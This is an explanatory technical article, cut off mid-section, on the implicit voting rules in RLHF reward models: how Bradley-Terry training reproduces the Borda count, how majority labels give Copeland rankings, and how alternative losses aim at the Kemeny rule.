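# Social choice axioms and the implicit voting rules in reward models and preference aggregation

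## Preference profiles, voting axioms and reward models

Social choice theory is the study of procedures that turn the votes, preferences or judgments of several individuals into one collective decision. Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda pioneered it in eighteenth-century France, where they disagreed about how to pick the winner of an election. Each started from a particular voting procedure and examined how it behaved. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the field its modern form in 1951. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), he instead started with properties that a reasonable procedure should have, now known as axioms, and asked which procedures have them.

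A reward model is a function, learned from human or AI judgments, that gives each answer to a prompt a single number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on the judgments of many people, then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. The people disagree, but the reward model gives each answer only one score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats reward modelling under disagreement as a form of preference aggregation, in which training fixes trade-offs between people's values whether or not anyone chose those trade-offs.

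The usual statistical reading instead treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this reading fits cases where a common truth exists, and that axioms may be the more suitable test where people disagree because their values differ.

### Profiles and aggregation rules

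A voter, or stakeholder, is a person, group or written principle whose ranking or score of the options is used to make the decision. A profile is the list of all voters' rankings of the same options. An aggregation rule is a function that maps each profile to a collective result, which can be a ranking, a set of scores, or a lottery (a probability distribution over the options).

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a profile in which five people rank three colours. This small example shows most of what can go wrong.

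| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | red | green | blue |
| 3, 4 and 5 | blue | red | green |

The next table gives the share of voters who prefer the colour in the row to the colour in the column.

| | red | green | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | – | 100% | 40% |
| green | 0% | – | 40% |
| blue | 60% | 60% | – |

The Borda count and pairwise majority voting choose different winners from these ballots. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, so an option's score is the number of times a voter ranks it above another option. Red gets 7 points (two firsts and three seconds), blue gets 6 (three firsts) and green gets 2, so the Borda ranking is red, blue, green. Pairwise majority voting compares each pair of options separately. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, and red beats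 green by five to nil, so the majority ranking is blue, red, green.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* stresses that an aggregation rule is a mapping from profiles to results rather than a set of instructions. Two different sets of instructions can amount to the same rule, so it makes sense to look for voting rules inside machine learning systems. If a training procedure returns the Borda ranking for every profile, it applies the Borda count, even if its designers never thought about elections. Such a rule is an implicit aggregation rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) extends the idea to learned systems in general, including auctions, and locates the implicit rule in the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

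Three voters who each pick one of two options can produce eight profiles. If ties are allowed as results, each profile has three possible results, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible voting rules. Most of them are absurd, such as the rule that always elects the option with fewer votes. Axioms narrow this set, and they also let someone describe a rule they did not write.

### The axioms

The following definitions are standard and close to those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, except for the last, which comes from Ge and colleagues. The examples use the five voters above.

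| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | If every voter prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a above b. | All five prefer red to green, so red must come out above green. |
| Anonymity | Swapping which voter holds which ranking does not change the result. | If voters 1 and 5 trade ballots, the result stays as it was. |
| Neutrality | Renaming the options renames the result and changes nothing else. | If red and blue trade places on every ballot, they trade places in the result. |
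| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The collective order of a and b depends only on how voters order a and b. | If voters 1 and 2 move green from second place to last, the order of red and blue must not change. |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no voter whose strict preferences prevail in every profile. | A rule that always copies voter 1's ballot fails. |
| Condorcet winner | An option that a majority prefers to each other option, taken one at a time. | Blue, by three to two against red and against green. |
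| Pairwise majority consistency | If the majority preferences over all pairs form a ranking, the rule returns that ranking. | The rule must return blue, red, green. |

Condorcet consistency is the axiom that a rule elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Pairwise majority consistency extends this requirement from the winner to the whole ranking. For reward models, Ge and colleagues apply it only when the chosen class of reward functions can produce the majority ranking.

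Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options, majority rule is the only rule that accepts every profile, satisfies anonymity and neutrality, and ensures that a tied or winning option wins if a voter switches to it. The choice of rule becomes contentious with three or more options, and a language model always has more than three possible answers.

Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments, and people have disputed nearly all of them. Even Pareto efficiency has a known weakness. Two men may both prefer fighting a duel to not fighting it because each overestimates his chance of winning. It is hard to see why a planner should defer to a unanimous preference based on beliefs that cannot both be right. Neutrality can also be the wrong requirement. A jury rule that needs a two-thirds vote to convict deliberately treats the two verdicts unequally.

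Independence needs more care than the other axioms because it is easily confused with a test that deletes an option. The example in the table compares two profiles over the same three colours. In the first, the Borda count gives red 7 and blue 6. After voters 1 and 2 move green to the bottom of their ballots, the scores are red 7, blue 8 and green 0. The collective order of red and blue has flipped even though no voter changed their ranking of the two, so the Borda count violates independence. Deleting green is a separate test, because the preferences stay fixed while the set of options shrinks. Arrow illustrated independence with a candidate who dies after the polls close. That example seems to fit the deletion test better, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars still dispute whether Arrow confused the two.

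*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats it as self-evident that a ranking built from human feedback should agree with unanimous and majority preferences. The unanimity requirement is nearly uncontroversial. The majority requirement is at issue in the old dispute between Condorcet and Borda, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as unsettled, with modern defenders on each side. In the five-voter profile, three voters rank blue first and the other two rank it last, while nobody ranks red last. A defender of Borda can say that red is the better compromise, and a defender of Condorcet can reply that choosing red denies three of the five voters their first choice. Both are accurate, but a reward model trained on these voters still has to favor one option.

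### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered a finite group of voters who each rank the options, ties allowed, and a rule that turns every such profile into a collective preference. He set five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every logically possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a strictly above b.
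- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each voter orders a and b the same way in two profiles, the collective order of a and b is the same in both.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter such that, for every profile and every pair, whenever that voter strictly prefers a to b the collective ranking does too.

Arrow's theorem is that, with two or more voters and more than two options, no rule satisfies all five.

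The trouble comes from a pattern that Condorcet found. Suppose one voter ranks red, green, blue; a second ranks green, blue, red; and a third ranks blue, red, green. Two of the three prefer red to green, two prefer green to blue, and two prefer blue to red, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Independence requires a rule to rank each pair using only the votes on that pair, and unrestricted domain requires it to handle profiles like this one, where the pairwise results may not form a ranking. Arrow's proof shows that if a rule satisfies independence, respects unanimity and always produces a ranking, it must follow one fixed voter, which non-dictatorship forbids.

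The theorem is most useful for classifying voting rules by the conditions they fail. Pairwise majority voting fails only social ordering, and the Borda count fails only independence. A reward model gives each answer a number, which puts the answers in order and so satisfies social ordering. Its implicit voting rule must therefore fail at least one of the other four conditions.

Majority voting avoids cycles when the voters' preferences are sufficiently alike. A profile is single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite position and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Preferences over tax rates are the usual example. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and a single-peaked profile, majority voting never cycles, and the favourite of the median voter wins. The five-voter profile is single-peaked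 on the line blue, red, green, so its majority preferences form a ranking without cycles. Cycles therefore don't explain why Borda and the majority disagree in that profile.

### The reward-model pipeline

In the standard pipeline described by Halpern and colleagues, a language model generates two or more answers to each prompt in a collection, and an annotator reads a pair of them and marks the better one. Sometimes annotators rank more than two answers, and developers often split the ranking into pairs, so a ranking of three answers becomes three comparisons. The resulting dataset is a list of triples, each containing the prompt x, the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻, but not the annotator's identity.

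To get from these labels to scores, developers need an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference of their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A gap of about 0.41 corresponds to a 60% share and a gap of about 2.2 to a 90% share. Training then adjusts the parameters θ of the reward model so as to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss over the dataset 𝒟:

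$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}} \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\Big)$$

Each comparison adds about 0.69 to the sum when the two answers have the same score, about 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 higher, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 lower. Minimising the sum is the same as finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds.

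It does not hold for the five voters. If the three colours are three possible answers to one prompt, blue beats both red and green with a 60% share, so its reward should exceed each of theirs by 0.41. Red and green would then have equal rewards, and the model would predict an even split between them, but every voter prefers red to green. No three rewards reproduce all three shares. The loss still has a minimum, so training returns a compromise, and the form of that compromise is the implicit aggregation rule. In the idealised case of unlimited comparisons and an unconstrained score for each answer, this rule ranks the answers by their Borda scores.

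The last stage trains the language model itself. Its policy π is the probability distribution over answers that it produces for a prompt, and the reference policy π_ref is the one it had before preference training. Developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

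The first part is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant β sets the relative weight of the two parts, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If training reaches the optimum, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its probability under the reference policy times e^(βr).

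Under that formula, small reward differences can have large effects. If blue and red were equally likely to begin with and red's reward is higher by 0.4, red becomes about 1.5 times as likely as blue when β is 1, and about 55 times as likely when β is 10. An aggregation choice that changes rewards only slightly can therefore determine almost everything users see. Halpern and colleagues also warn that a reward model with attractive aggregation properties can still lead to a policy that lacks them.

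### Voters, ballots and options in the pipeline

Applying the axioms requires deciding what counts as a voter and what counts as an option. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) gives the most careful mapping, which the table below follows in outline.

| Voting term | In an election | In the reward-model pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | A member of a fixed electorate | An annotator, from a pool that may not represent the public |
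| Ballot | A ranking of all the candidates | Labels on a few pairs of answers |
| Option | One of a fixed, finite list of candidates | A prompt together with an answer, from an unlimited supply |
| Outcome | A winner, or the top few | A score for every answer, including answers that nobody has judged |

Some of these entries can be defined in more than one way. Dai and Fleisig treat each pair of prompt and answer as an option, because the reward model must be able to score any such pair, even though annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. Maura-Rivero and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and treat the answers as the options. For them the outcome is the final policy, which is a lottery over answers, so they judge the whole process as a rule that maps profiles to lotteries. For Ge and colleagues, the outcome is the reward model's ranking of answers from highest to lowest reward.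 The same system can satisfy an axiom when the outcome is the ranking and violate it when the outcome is the lottery, so a claim that RLHF violates an axiom is incomplete unless it specifies which output is being tested.

The voters can also be principles rather than people. In methods such as Constitutional AI, developers steer a model with a list of written principles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter that compares answers by its own standard, such as which is more helpful or which is less toxic. If those two principles are the only voters, a Pareto violation occurs when an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another gets the higher reward.

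Dai and Fleisig see a larger difficulty in the ballots and the options. Classical axioms assume a finite list of options and a full ranking from every voter. In RLHF, the number of possible answers is unbounded, each annotator sees only a few answers, each answer reaches only a few annotators, and nothing guarantees which annotators judge which answers. Most pairs of answers have no majority preference in the data because nobody compared them. Dai and Fleisig conclude that an axiom for reward models must apply to scores, since there is no single winner, and must distinguish claims about the answers and voters seen in training from claims about all possible answers and the whole population.

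They restate three axioms on this basis. Each voter i in the population has a score u_i(a) for every option a, and the reward model has a learned score f(a). Unanimity, their counterpart of Pareto efficiency, requires that if u_i(a) exceeds u_i(b) by more than a margin ε for every voter, then f(a) exceeds f(b) by more than ε. They include the margin because very small preferences may not matter. Condorcet consistency requires the same of f whenever the average of u_i(a) − u_i(b) over the population exceeds ε. Consistency requires that if the rule would put a above b by the margin for every sufficiently large subgroup of voters, it also does so for the whole population.

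In the second restatement, Dai and Fleisig offer the average as a way to capture majority preference, but the average also depends on how strongly each voter feels. Suppose three voters prefer blue to red by one unit each, and two prefer red to blue by three units each. The average favours red by 0.6, so with a margin of zero the restated axiom requires red above blue, although 60% of the voters prefer blue. Anyone who reports that a reward model is "Condorcet consistent" therefore needs to specify whether they mean the majority or the average. The average depends on the strength of preferences, which pairwise labels do not directly record.

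Dai and Fleisig find no clear equivalent in reward modeling for resolvability (the rule never produces a tie) or the majority criterion (an option that most voters rank first must win), since picking a winner is no longer the main aim. They consider strategyproofness (no voter gains by misreporting a preference) less pressing than in elections, because there are so many options and the result is a scoring function.

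## How fitting a reward model applies the Borda count

The proof that Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda score uses an idealised setting with one prompt and a finite set of answers. Annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, and enough times that the labels match the exact share of voters who prefer each answer in the pair. Each answer has its own reward, which can take any value. Halpern and colleagues use this kind of setting to isolate the aggregation rule from the effects of sparse data and the limits of a network that has to generalise from it, both of which influence real reward models.

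### The proof

Write p_ab for the share of voters who prefer answer a to answer b, so that p_ab + p_ba = 1. The Borda score of a is the sum of its shares against all the other answers:

$$B(a) = \sum_{b \neq a} p_{ab}$$

For the five voters, red scores 0.4 against blue and 1 against green, so B(red) = 1.4. Multiplying by the number of voters gives red's 7 Borda points. The two scores always match this way when every voter ranks all the options without ties. *An axiomatic characterization of the Borda mean rule* gives the general conversion between pairwise margins and points.

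The loss adds up one term for each pair of answers, weighted by the votes on each side:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum_{\{a,b\}} \Big[\, p_{ab}\log\big(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}\big) + p_{ba}\log\big(1+e^{-(r_b-r_a)}\big) \Big]$$

If the rewards r minimise this loss, then r_a > r_b exactly when B(a) > B(b). The proof has three steps.

**Differentiate.** Changing r_a affects only the pairs that contain a. For the pair of a and b, the derivative of the first term is p_ab(σ(r_a − r_b) − 1) and the derivative of the second is p_ba σ(r_a − r_b). Since the two shares add up to 1, the sum simplifies to σ(r_a − r_b) − p_ab, which is the model's predicted share for a minus the actual share. Over all pairs,

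$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r_a} = \sum_{b\neq a}\big[\sigma(r_a-r_b) - p_{ab}\big]$$

**Set the derivative to zero.** At the minimum this holds for every answer, so

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma(r_a-r_b) = B(a)$$

The model can be wrong about individual contests, but its errors for each answer cancel out, so its predicted total for that answer equals the true Borda score.

We add σ(0) = ½ to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself. The left side is then f(r_a), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r_c) over all answers c. The function f is the same for every answer, so f(r_a) = B(a) + ½ and f(r_b) = B(b) + ½. Since σ is strictly increasing, f is too, so the answer with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

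These steps hold whether or not the Bradley-Terry model is true. If it is true, the fitted rewards reproduce every vote share, and the Borda ranking matches the majority ranking. Otherwise, only the totals are guaranteed to match, but they are enough to determine the ranking.

The theorem assumes that the loss has a minimum. It has none if the answers split into two groups and every voter prefers every answer in the first group to every answer in the second, because widening the gap between the two groups' rewards always lowers the loss. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) solves this by adding a penalty of (λ/2)Σr_a² to the loss, where λ is a small positive constant, which guarantees a single minimum. The penalty adds λt to f(t), which is still increasing, so the rewards give the same Borda ranking.

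### Fitting the five voters

For the red, green and blue profile, the conditions in the second step are three equations. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't affect these equations, so blue's reward can be set to 0. Red's reward is then about 0.305 and green's is about −1.241. The next table compares the vote shares with the shares these rewards predict.

| Contest | Share of voters | Share predicted by the fitted rewards |
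|---|---|---|
| red over blue | 40% | 57.6% |
| blue over green | 60% | 77.6% |
| red over green | 100% | 82.4% |

The predicted totals are correct, at 0.576 + 0.824 = 1.4 for red, 1.2 for blue and 0.4 for green. But each pairwise prediction is wrong by 17.6 percentage points. The model overstates red's support against blue and understates its support against green.

The first error reverses a majority. The model predicts that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when 60% prefer blue to red. More data would not correct this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. The error occurs because red's unanimous win over green raises red's reward more than blue's two narrow wins raise blue's.

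Policy training magnifies the error. With β = 10 and equal starting probabilities, the optimal policy gives red a probability of about 95% and blue less than 5%. Halpern and colleagues show that, in general, training multiplies an answer's probability by a larger factor when the answer has a higher Borda score.

### From tournaments to hidden context

Ernst Zermelo published the equation in the second step in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. According to Halpern and colleagues, all of them assumed that the win probabilities actually followed a Bradley-Terry model, in which case Borda and majority voting agree. Halpern and colleagues credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version closest to the theorem above.

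Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF and generalized it to cover hidden context. They define this as anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or mood, or facts that were available to the annotator but not to the model. An answer a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and p_ab is the probability over z that u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z), with ties counting as half. These probabilities enter the same loss, so the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda scores across contexts. A single annotator who judges by different standards on different days therefore counts as several voters.

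They checked the theorem on an artificial problem. The options were the numbers from 0 to 1, and the hidden context was a coin flip. An option below 0.8 was worth its own value. An option of 0.8 or more was worth twice its value on heads and nothing on tails. The average value therefore rises steadily from 0 to 1. The Borda score, which is the share of comparisons an option wins, climbs to 0.9 just below 0.8 and then drops to 0.45, because on tails the options from 0.8 up lose to every option below 0.8. The learned rewards followed the Borda score closely and departed from the average value.

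A second experiment used real preference data from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Half of its comparisons record which answer is more helpful and honest, and the other half which is more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on the combined data. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot.

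| Training data | Jailbreak prompts where the harmful answer scored higher than the safe one | Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They attribute the combined model's 25.1% to Borda aggregation of two competing objectives. The experiment shows that pooling the labels made the model less resistant to jailbreaks. It is weaker evidence for Borda in particular, because many other ways of combining the two objectives would also give an intermediate result.

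### Which axioms the fitted ranking satisfies

Since the ranking is the Borda ranking, its properties follow from those of the Borda count:

- Pareto efficiency holds. Suppose every voter prefers a to b. Any voter who prefers b to a third answer c then also prefers a to c, so a does at least as well as b against every other answer. It also wins the contest between the two, so its Borda score is higher by at least 1. This result depends on each answer having its own free reward, and it can fail when answers share parameters.
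- Anonymity and neutrality hold. The loss contains only vote shares, so neither the identity of a voter nor the name of an answer matters.
- Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency fail, because the fitted ranking puts red above blue, the Condorcet winner.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails, because moving green on some ballots can reverse the order of red and blue.

The ranking also fails the majority criterion, and the more answers there are, the larger the majority whose first choice can lose. With n answers, an answer is sure to win if and only if more than (n − 1)/n of the voters rank it first. That threshold is 67% for three answers, 75% for four and 89% for nine. Suppose 85% of voters rank answer a first and b second among nine answers, while the other 15% rank b first and a last. Answer a has a Borda score of 6.8 and b has 7.15, so the reward model ranks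 b first.

The fitted reward model can rank a Condorcet winner below another answer but never last. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in each of its contests, so its Borda score is above the average of (n − 1)/2.

### Arguments for and against Borda

Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over deep support. An answer scores well if it does reasonably well against most alternatives, even if another answer beats it head to head. Borda therefore tends to pick compromises that no group strongly objects to and to rank polarising answers lower. This is an advantage for a chatbot that serves millions of people with the same model.

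The classic criticism of this tendency is that an answer everyone finds tolerable can outrank a distinctive one that many people love and others dislike, so the model learns to be bland. Whether this is a fault depends on the question. A cautious middle answer may suit a political dispute but is less welcome when someone asks for a poem.

When Borda overrules a majority, it does not necessarily favor the option that people value more on average. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value option a at 10 and the rest value it at 0. For option b, 90% value it at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values option c at 2. Option a beats each of the others with 60% of the vote and has the highest average value, at 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c. But b beats c with 90% of the vote, which gives b a Borda score of 1.3 against 1.2 for a, so the reward model ranks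 b first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda also gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three voters who favour blue falsely rank red last, red falls from 7 points to 5 and blue wins with 6. Annotators who wanted to influence a model could do the same by rejecting their favourite's strongest rival in every comparison.

### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

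The Borda result assumes that the loss uses the full split of votes on each pair. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that if developers reduce each pair to a single majority label before training, the same loss produces rewards that follow the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win.

If we replace each share p_ab in the proof above with 1 when a majority prefers a to b and with 0 when a majority prefers b, the sum B(a) becomes the number of majority contests that a wins. The rest of the proof stays the same. In the five-voter profile, blue wins two contests, red wins one and green wins none, so the ranking becomes blue, red, green.

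These labels often leave the loss without a minimum. A Condorcet winner wins every contest, so raising its reward always reduces the loss. A small penalty on the size of the rewards again fixes this. With λ = 0.1, the rewards are about 1.76 for blue, 0 for red and −1.76 for green. With λ = 0.01, they are about 3.39, 0 and −3.39. The ranking is the same, but the gaps depend on the penalty and no longer reflect how divided the voters were. Blue's three-to-two win over red produces the same gap as red's five-to-nil win over green.

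Discarding the margins this way satisfies the majority axioms. A Condorcet winner wins every contest, so it comes first. If the majority preferences form a ranking, each answer has one more win than the next, so the fitted rewards reproduce that ranking. Pareto efficiency also holds, because an answer that everyone prefers to b wins every contest that b wins, plus the contest against b. Independence still fails, as Arrow's theorem requires. Copeland is also of little use when the majority preferences form a cycle. In a cycle of three answers, each wins one contest, so all three have the same reward, even if one majority was overwhelming and another very thin.

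### One annotator's label is a sample

Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems use majority-vote labels and treat the remaining disagreement as noise, whereas Xiao and colleagues write that developers usually collect only one label per comparison because a second would double the cost.

Xiao and colleagues argue that one label per pair has the same effect as a majority vote because, as with majority labels, the recorded share for each pair is either 0 or 1. They prove that standard Bradley-Terry training then satisfies pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency. They offer this as a reason RLHF works well in practice even though the Borda count fails both axioms.

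The theorem is correct, but its "majority" is a majority of the labels in the dataset, and only one person labels each pair. The axioms matter for what they imply about the whole group of voters. The five-voter profile shows how much the majority of labels can differ from the majority of voters. Suppose a different random voter labels each pair. All five voters prefer red to green, so that label always favours red. Each of the other two labels has a 60% chance of favouring blue.

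| Labels drawn for blue's two contests | Probability | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| blue over red, blue over green | 36% | blue, red, green |
| red over blue, blue over green | 24% | red, blue, green |
| red over blue, green over blue | 16% | red, green, blue |
| blue over red, green over blue | 24% | three-way tie |

Training returns the group's majority ranking only 36% of the time. Red comes out on top 40% of the time, more often than blue. The tie in the last row also violates Pareto efficiency, because red and green get equal rewards even though everyone prefers red. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that Pareto efficiency fails with single labels, and they attribute the failure to annotators whose own preferences are cyclic. In this example, every voter has a consistent ranking, and the cycle comes from combining different people's labels.

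If one labeller compares all the pairs for a prompt, cycles disappear, but the group's preferences still do not decide the result. Xiao and colleagues quote an OpenAI procedure in which each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. A reward fitted to that prompt alone would copy the ranking of whoever happened to label it. In the five-voter example, blue would come first 60% of the time and last 40% of the time.

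Real reward models are trained on many prompts at once. With one label per pair, the result for a single prompt is unpredictable, but it approaches the Borda ranking when the model pools many similar prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts ask essentially the same question, with the same three answers in slightly different words, and a new random annotator labels each pair. A model that treats these prompts alike is trained on about 600 labels for blue over red and about 400 for red over blue. The average loss over such labels is the loss in the original proof, with p_ab equal to the population share.

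Taking the majority of several labels moves the result towards Copeland, but only gradually. Suppose a panel labels each pair, with its annotators drawn at random from a large population that has the same vote shares as the five voters. A panel of three favours blue over red about 65% of the time, and a panel of five about 68%. With pooled prompts, blue's Borda score passes red's only when that figure exceeds two-thirds. A reward model trained on majority labels from panels of three would therefore still rank red first, while panels of five would be just enough to put blue first. The number of annotators per comparison, usually a budget decision, determines which answer wins in this case.

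Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majority preferences "largely incidental", a result of cost limits that allow only one labeller per comparison. They recommend explicit majority labels for developers who can afford several annotators, which is sound advice for anyone who wants the Copeland rule. The theorem for single labels does not show that existing reward models respect the majorities in the population, so it cannot explain their success that way.

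### Changing the loss

A developer can also keep all the votes and replace the loss. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes two losses that gradient-based training can minimise, one intended to reproduce the Copeland rule and the other the Kemeny rule. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the voters least often, counting one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair the other way. In the five-voter profile, the ranking blue, red, green has four disagreements, the fewest possible, while red, blue, green has five, so the Kemeny rule puts blue first.

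For a single comparison, let Δ be the reward of the first answer minus the reward of the second, and let y be 1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and −1 otherwise. The loss for the Kemeny rule, which An and colleagues call Soft Kemeny, is

$$\ell_{\text{Kemeny}} = \sigma\!\left(-\frac{y\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

The constant τ controls how sharply the loss changes around a gap of zero. When τ is small, the loss is almost 0 if the rewards agree with the label and almost 1 if they disagree. The total loss over all comparisons is therefore close to the number of disagreements, which the Kemeny rule minimises. An and colleagues prove that any ranking the loss-minimising rewards approach as τ shrinks to zero is a Kemeny ranking. If the reward model cannot produce a Kemeny ranking, the limit is a ranking with the fewest disagreements among those it can produce.

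When a reward model puts a pair in the wrong order, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps growing as the gap between the two rewards widens, so a unanimous comparison can shift the rewards enough to reverse the order of a pair on which voters are more evenly split. The Soft Kemeny loss never exceeds 1 per comparison, however large the gap is.

The second loss, Soft Copeland, is

$$\ell_{\text{Copeland}} = -y\,\tanh\!\Big[\kappa\Big(\sigma\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{\tau}\big)-\tfrac12\Big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

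The first term rewards agreement with the label and levels off once the gap is large, and κ sets how quickly it does so. The second term is a penalty that stops the gaps from growing without limit.

An and colleagues prove that for any single pair, the best gap has the same sign as the majority preference. This does not establish the Copeland rule, because they also show that the Bradley-Terry loss has the same property, yet it gives the Borda ranking when there are several answers. They also prove that a soft score computed from a given set of rewards becomes a count of wins minus losses in the limit. But an answer wins here when its reward is higher than another's, so any strict ranking has this property, and the result does not determine which ranking training will produce.

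When the penalty λ is very small, the gaps between rewards grow until the first term of the loss is flat. Each label then lowers the loss by a fixed amount if it agrees with the rewards and raises it by the same amount if it disagrees, so minimising the loss means minimising the number of disagreements, which is the Kemeny rule. When λ is very large, the gaps stay close to zero and the first term is nearly a straight line. Setting the derivative to zero then makes each reward proportional to B(a) − (n − 1)/2, which gives the Borda ranking. The loss therefore moves from Kemeny to Borda as λ grows, and neither extreme is Copeland.

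The Kemeny and Copeland rules differ only when the majority preferences contain a cycle. Suppose 70% of voters prefer red to green, 65% prefer green to blue and 55% prefer blue to red. Each colour wins one contest, so the Copeland rule gives a three-way tie. The Kemeny rule reverses the narrowest majority preference, blue over red, and ranks the colours red, green, blue. The Soft Copeland loss with a small penalty gives the same ranking.

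An and colleagues list the axioms that each rule satisfies. Both new losses satisfy the Condorcet property, which Bradley-Terry lacks. Like Bradley-Terry, they satisfy Pareto efficiency and fail independence. The list also says that Kemeny is Condorcet consistent but fails the majority criterion, which cannot be right. An option that most voters rank first beats every other option head to head, so it is the Condorcet winner and any Condorcet-consistent rule must elect it.

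Their experiments used synthetic preferences over five, seven or nine options, with one free reward per option. Some preferences were consistent with a ranking, some were close to ties and some were cyclic. Soft Kemeny came much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the Bradley-Terry loss did. When the experiments mixed several hidden contexts, Soft Kemeny always chose the Condorcet winner, while Bradley-Terry often did not. Puzzlingly, the Bradley-Terry loss stayed far from the Kemeny ranking even when the preferences came from a single consistent set of utilities. If the chance of preferring an option rises with its utility advantage, as it does in the usual models, Borda and Kemeny give the same ranking in that setting, so the distance must come from something else, such as sampling noise or incomplete training. Similar problems may have affected the other comparisons. None of the experiments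 involved a language model or human labels.

The new losses are also harder to minimise. The Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the rewards, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum when each answer has its own reward. Soft Kemeny is not convex, and its gradient is very small for pairs that are badly out of order. If a pair is in the wrong order by 10 units and τ is 1, the size of the gradient is almost 1 for Bradley-Terry but about 0.00005 for Soft Kemeny. Training may therefore never correct a pair that starts far out of order. Raising τ helps, but it also moves the loss further from the Kemeny rule.

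The table below lists the voting rule that each combination of labels and loss implies, assuming that every answer has its own free reward and that annotators compare all pairs equally often. The majority axioms column covers both Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency, judged against the preferences of all voters.

| Labels | Loss | Implied rule | Pareto efficiency | Majority axioms | Independence |
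|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full split of votes on each pair | Bradley-Terry | Borda | Yes | No | No |
| Majority label of the whole group | Bradley-Terry with a small penalty | Copeland | Yes | Yes | No |
| One random annotator per pair, a single prompt | Bradley-Terry with a small penalty | Copeland applied to the sampled labels | No | No | No |
| One random annotator per pair, many equivalent prompts pooled | Bradley-Terry | Borda, approximately | Yes | No | No |
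| Full split of votes on each pair | Soft Copeland with a very small penalty | Kemeny | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full split of votes on each pair | Soft Kemeny with τ close to zero | Kemeny | Yes | Yes | No |

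## Whose labels count, and how much

The Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on who gave each label. It therefore guarantees anonymity among labels, which amounts to anonymity among people only if everyone gives the same number of labels.

### One label, one vote

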